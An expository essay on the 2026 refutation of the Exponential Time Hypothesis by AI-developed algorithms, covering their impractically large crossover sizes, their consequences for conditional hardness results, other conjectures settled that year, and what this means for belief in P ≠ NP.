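Experts were careful about the strongest assumptions of this sort. The strong version of the hypothesis, SETH, says roughly that when clauses may have more than three options, no method does much better than trying all 2^n choices. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions*, a 2016 post on the blog Computational Complexity, the theorist Lance Fortnow named SETH among several assumptions and wrote that "we can't be completely confident that these assumptions are true", though he thought that computer scientists "will not likely disprove these assumptions in the near future". SETH lasted another ten years and eight months. It implies the original hypothesis, so disproving the original also disproved SETH. Fortnow's caution was about SETH, and he did not say how sure he was of the weaker original hypothesis.

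### The refutation

OpenAI announced its algorithm on 26 October 2026. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), it works for clauses of any fixed length and also counts the solutions. Its running time is 2 raised to a constant times

n × log log n / √(log n)

Anthropic's algorithm has the same bound. If the constant were 1 and the logarithms were base 2, the exponent would be 0.66n when n is 2^100, 0.13n when n is 2^10,000 and 0.02n when n is 2^1,000,000. The exponent eventually drops below cn for every positive c, which is all a refutation requires.

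Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, explains where the square root comes from. Anthropic's algorithm turns the formula into one enormous sum over a network of K nodes. Every two nodes share some bits, and each node has a table that gives a number for every setting of its bits. Each term of the sum is the product of the numbers from all the tables for one setting of all the bits. Adding the terms one by one would be exhaustive search, so the algorithm rewrites the sum as a combination of other sums, some added and some subtracted, each of which takes less computation. It then merges groups of nodes and repeats the process.

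Each round squares the number of nodes the method can handle and multiplies the exponent by 1/√2, or about 0.71. On a simplified count that starts from 2 nodes, networks of 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 nodes have exponents of 0.71, 0.5, 0.35 and 0.25 times the number of bits. These fractions equal 1/√(log₂ K), where K is the number of nodes.

OpenAI released a Lean proof of a slightly weaker running time, which is still enough to refute the hypothesis. It also asked Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT, to lead an outside examination, and he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026), OpenAI neither paid them nor asked for confidentiality. Impagliazzo called the first version completely unreadable, so the team prepared a clearer one before the release.

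Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted a shorter, simpler proof with a somewhat slower algorithm. Kintali's shows directly that for every fixed ε above 0 there is an algorithm with exponent εn. A month later, as Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary, self-contained 18-page refutation. They used ChatGPT extensively to explore the problem but say that the main ideas behind the constructions are theirs. Shortening the refutation was probably easier than shortening the Riemann proof, because any exponent smaller than cn for every constant c above 0 refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so an author can simplify the proof by accepting a worse bound.

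### Why the gain appears only at impractical sizes

Each 29% cut in the exponent requires squaring the size of the network, so the savings come extremely slowly. Majdoddin estimates that, for general 3-SAT, Anthropic's proved bound beats the best older algorithms only above 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables. His own improvements lower this threshold to about 2^(8.6 × 10^9), a number with about 2.6 billion digits, compared with about 80 digits for the number of atoms in the observable universe. OpenAI's main algorithm amounts to exhaustive search below about 2^(1.09 × 10^10) variables.

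Majdoddin calculates that, even with better constants, no algorithm built on the same pattern can gain on general 3-SAT with fewer than about 2^6000 variables. The programs engineers use to solve real formulas are therefore unaffected.

These sizes also show why practical experience with 3-SAT was poor evidence for the hypothesis. If the known algorithms are typical, results on formulas small enough to write down would look the same whether the hypothesis is true or false. Similarly, every computed value of π(x) is smaller than li(x), although the inequality reverses for some larger x. The reasons for believing the hypothesis had to come from theory, and theorists had found no subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT.

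### What happens to results that assumed it

A theorem of the form "if the hypothesis is true, this problem is hard" is still a theorem, but it is no longer a reason to think the problem is hard. The problem may be easier than people thought, or just as hard for some other reason.

Some of the conclusions turned out to be false. One of Fortnow's examples is that finding the largest group of mutual friends among n people would take time 2^(cn) for some positive c. The new algorithms are faster than that. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists Independent Set among the problems they speed up. Independent Set is the problem of finding the largest group in which no two people are friends, which is the same as Fortnow's example with friends and strangers swapped.

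In Cluster Editing, one adds or removes at most k links so that a network splits into separate groups with every possible link inside each group. Yixin Cao and Jianer Chen had conjectured that the problem has an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than k. Other researchers showed that this was impossible if the Exponential Time Hypothesis was true. The hypothesis's refutation reopened the question but did not settle it, because the existing ways of turning the problem into 3-SAT produced formulas that were too long. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) gives a better conversion and proves the conjecture.

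Other problems cannot yet be solved any faster. The best algorithm for finding the shortest round trip through n cities still takes roughly 2^n steps, because converting the problem to 3-SAT uses too many variables. The same is true of problems whose solution must be connected. A natural way to express that condition uses about n log n variables, and the new running time for that many variables is longer than 2^n steps.

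Many of the old conclusions survive in a slightly weaker form under an older assumption. In 1990, Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt conjectured that no algorithm solves satisfiability in time 2^(L^(1−ε)) for any ε above 0, where L is the length of the formula. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is equivalent to the same claim about 3-SAT with the number of variables, n, in place of L. The new algorithms don't come close to refuting the conjecture. At n = 2^10,000, with constants set to 1, they divide the exponent by about 7.5, while refuting the conjecture with ε as small as 0.01 would require dividing it by 2^100.

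Brunner and colleagues prove that if a reduction turns a formula of size s into another problem of size L = s^b, the 1990 conjecture rules out running times of 2^(L^(1/b − ε)) for that problem. Turning a formula into a planar one squares its size, so b is 2. For planar problems, the Exponential Time Hypothesis ruled out any exponent that grows more slowly than √n. The 1990 conjecture still rules out n^0.499, but it is too weak to separate exponents as close as k and k log k.

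Gasarch, Erik Demaine and Mohammad Hajiaghayi had recently published a book on results of this kind, and Fortnow called its timing bad. Demaine is also among the researchers who now propose returning to the 1990 conjecture. They object to a *WIRED* headline that called decades of research "irrelevant". They are mostly right about the individual results, but the episode still shows a weakness in the case for the hypothesis. Researchers had adopted the stronger of two assumptions, although the evidence hardly distinguished between them. A theory with every exponent very slightly smaller would have agreed with almost everything they knew.

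### Multiplying numbers, and trust in pretty bounds

Earlier in October OpenAI had overturned another belief about running times. Long multiplication of two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured that n log n steps are enough, up to a constant factor, and in 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found an algorithm that achieves this. Many people expected that no algorithm could be faster.

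OpenAI's algorithm takes n(log n)^(1−κ) steps, where κ is 2^−82. Gasarch reports in *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that volunteers verified the algorithm in Lean and raised κ to 2^−14.38, or about 0.00005. Even with the larger κ, and ignoring constants, the algorithm would halve the number of steps only for numbers with about 2^(2^21,321) binary digits.

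Gasarch uses the case to ask when a bound looks final. He thinks n log n was "pretty enough to be optimal" and that the new bound is too ugly. For matrix multiplication, the best known exponent had fallen only from 2.376 in 1990 to about 2.371 in August 2026, and nobody thought such numbers were the true value. Then OpenAI reached 2.25 for matrices of complex numbers. Gasarch finds this pretty enough to be the answer, and joked that he would believe it if nobody improved on it within 23 days.

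His third example is a version of the round-trip problem in which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. In 1976 Nicos Christofides and Anatoliy Serdyukov independently found fast algorithms that guarantee a trip at most 1.5 times the shortest length. Some people thought 1.5 was the limit and tried to prove it. In 2020 Anna Karlin, Nathan Klein and Shayan Oveis Gharan lowered the guaranteed ratio by 10^−36. Nobody thinks the new figure is final, and Klein told Gasarch he expects the true limit to be 4/3.

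A pretty bound is weak evidence of optimality, because bounds that are not optimal are often pretty too, just as Poincaré's mistaken ideas were usually elegant. The first algorithm people find is likely to be simple, and simple algorithms have simple running times. The n² of long multiplication and the exponent 3 of ordinary matrix multiplication are both pretty, but neither is final. Strassen beat the exponent 3 in 1969. An n log n bound also looks final but isn't, and it often comes from halving a problem log n times and doing about n steps of work at each stage.

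An ugly bound is a better guide, because long strings of decimals usually come from fine-tuning a method, not from the problem itself. But this rule also has exceptions, such as the exponent for self-avoiding walks in three dimensions, which seems to be about 0.5876 and has no known simple formula.

An elegant conjectured value deserves more trust when the proven upper and lower bounds are already close to it. Paul Erdős conjectured that n points in d-dimensional space, where d is at least 3, always determine at least about n^(2/d) different distances. A grid of points shows that the number can be that low. By 2008, József Solymosi and Van Vu had proved a lower bound of about n^0.417 for d = 4, against the conjectured n^0.5. *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* (Gasarch, 2026) lists OpenAI's proof of the full conjecture as one of the surprises. The belief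 that multiplying n-digit numbers takes about n log n steps had much less support. An algorithm achieved that speed, but nobody had proved that more than about n steps are necessary, which is just the time it takes to read the digits.

### Five statements settled in 2026

Three more well-known conjectures were settled in 2026, and experts had expressed opinions or worked on each of them for years.

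In 2002, Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns puzzles in which each rule links two variables so that the value of one determines the value of the other. It is easy to tell whether all the rules can be satisfied at once. Khot conjectured that, when the variables have enough possible values, it is as hard as 3-SAT to tell puzzles in which nearly all the rules can be satisfied from puzzles in which hardly any can.

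The conjecture VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. A table with rows a, b and c, d has determinant ad − bc and permanent ad + bc. For large tables, both are sums of an enormous number of products. A well-known shortcut makes determinants quick to compute, and the conjecture implies that permanents have no such shortcut.

The polynomial Hirsch conjecture is that one can get between any two corners of a flat-faced solid, in any number of dimensions, along a number of edges that is at most a fixed power of the number of faces. The original conjecture had a much lower limit, which for a cube is 3 edges. Francisco Santos refuted the original in 2010, but not the polynomial version.

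| Statement | Opinion beforehand | Main grounds | Outcome in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | Standard working assumption; Fortnow was not completely confident of the strong version in 2016 | No subexponential algorithm; many consistent consequences | Refuted |
| n log n steps are optimal for multiplying integers | Widely expected | A simple bound that an algorithm reached in 2019 | Refuted |
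| Unique Games Conjecture | Fortnow was not completely confident in 2016; Gasarch repeatedly forecast a proof | It explained why approximation algorithms stopped where they did | Proved |
| VP ≠ VNP | Leslie Valiant's conjecture of 1979, widely believed | Resemblance to P ≠ NP; no shortcut for permanents | Proved |
| Polynomial Hirsch conjecture | Gil Kalai led an open online attempt to prove it from 2010 | Gil Kalai and Daniel Kleitman had proved a limit only slightly larger than a polynomial | Refuted |

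Three of the five went against the favoured view, or at least against the conjecture, but this doesn't mean that experts are wrong 60% of the time. People remember these statements because they are famous and had dramatic outcomes. A list of every small lemma that someone believed and then proved that year would look very different. The opinions also aren't comparable, because a working assumption, a forecast and an attempted proof express different degrees of confidence, and nobody recorded probabilities.

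Some statements could realistically be refuted but not proved. One algorithm was enough to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but a proof of it would also have proved P ≠ NP, which nobody knows how to do. If researchers believe ten hardness assumptions and nine of them are true, the false one is the most likely to be settled first, while the other nine stay open. The settled cases would then make the researchers' judgment look poor, even though they were right about nine of the ten.

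Experts were also unreliable at predicting when a problem would be solved, even when they were right about the answer. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, Gasarch (2026) recalls that in 2006 he expected a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture by 2011, and in 2016 he expected one by 2026. By January 2026 he expected it to take another ten or twenty years, and the proof came about seven months later. He wrote "I am not surprised at the result" about a new lower bound for van der Waerden numbers, which concern evenly spaced numbers of a single colour, but he was surprised that anyone had proved it.

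### Whether belief in P ≠ NP has better grounds

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which grows like a fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed answer in polynomial time. 3-SAT is in NP because a computer can check proposed values for the variables clause by clause. In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently showed that a fast method for any one of certain problems, including 3-SAT, would give a fast method for every problem in NP. These problems are called NP-complete. Whether P equals NP was still open in early December 2026.

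Gasarch polled researchers and found that 61% thought P ≠ NP in 2002, 83% in 2012 and 88% in 2019, when the figure was 99% among those he counted as experts. The polls measure agreement, and the people who agree may all be relying on the same few reasons. Fortnow gave his reasons in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 3 December 2026). If P = NP, some algorithm can find a needle in a mostly unstructured haystack, which "just doesn't seem possible" to him. He says his beliefs have not wavered, though he acknowledges that this is not a proof. The same intuition would have supported the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

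The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Gowers quotes at length, gives a better argument. Researchers have shown that thousands of problems are NP-complete and have found fast algorithms for thousands of others. If even one problem had turned up on both lists, P would equal NP. Aaronson calls whatever keeps the lists apart an "invisible fence", and says the hypothesis has had thousands of chances to fail.

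3-SAT gives the clearest example of a sharp threshold between easy and hard approximation. When a formula has no solution, one can still try to satisfy as many clauses as possible. Any choice of values for three variables breaks exactly one of the eight possible clauses on them, so the best possible score for a formula made of those eight clauses is 7/8. In any formula whose clauses each have three different variables, random values satisfy 7/8 of the clauses on average, and a fast algorithm can always match this. Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any larger fraction is NP-complete, even when a perfect solution exists. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture establishes more thresholds of this kind. For example, a simple algorithm for choosing the fewest points that touch every link in a network gets within a factor of 2 of the best answer, and guaranteeing any smaller constant factor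 is hard.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis had also had hundreds of chances to fail, because it implies lower bounds on the running times of many problems, and an algorithm that beat any of these bounds would have refuted it. In many cases the best known algorithm almost matched the bound, as with the √n in the exponent for problems on planar networks. These tests were less independent than they looked. Reductions link the problems so tightly that most of the tests depended on whether anyone had thought of a new kind of algorithm, and nobody had. Similarly, the thousands of NP-complete problems are thousands of ways to look for one discovery. They count as more than one test because people from many fields attacked them with different tools, but as far fewer than thousands.

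The refutation should have lowered confidence in P ≠ NP a little. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies P ≠ NP, so refuting it rules out some of the ways P ≠ NP could have been true. Suppose someone was 97% sure of P ≠ NP and 85% sure of the hypothesis. They gave 12% to P ≠ NP with the hypothesis false, and 3% to P = NP. The refutation leaves only those two cases, so their confidence in P ≠ NP drops to 12/15, or 80%. Someone who had been only 60% sure of the hypothesis would drop to about 92%. Fortnow's unwavering belief in P ≠ NP is reasonable only if he always thought the hypothesis might fail by a narrow margin.

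The improvement was small. For a million variables, with constants set to 1, the running time of exhaustive search is 2 to the power of 1,000,000, and the new bound lowers that exponent to about 967,000. A polynomial-time algorithm would need an exponent that is a small multiple of 20. The remaining gap is some reason to think P ≠ NP is true by a wide margin, but the first steps towards a polynomial-time algorithm might also be small.

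Fortnow also expects no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". A reader objected that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of research in months, and that people could have said the same a few hundred years ago about the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, which mathematicians eventually proved. Forecasts like his did badly in 2026, but for P versus NP there are theorems that explain the difficulty, and they are a better reason to expect a long wait than the number of people who have failed. Gasarch mentions one about oracles, imaginary devices that answer certain questions instantly. P equals NP with some oracles but not with others, so an argument that works equally well with any oracle can't settle the question.

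The fence is also better evidence that no usable algorithm solves NP-complete problems than that P ≠ NP. An algorithm that takes n^1000 steps runs in polynomial time, but it would need 10^1000 steps for an input of length 10. Fortnow accepts that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone to use. Once a natural problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, someone usually finds one with a small exponent, which counts against this possibility. But researchers were looking for algorithms that they could understand and hoped to run, and the algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis help only at input sizes that nobody had reason to consider.
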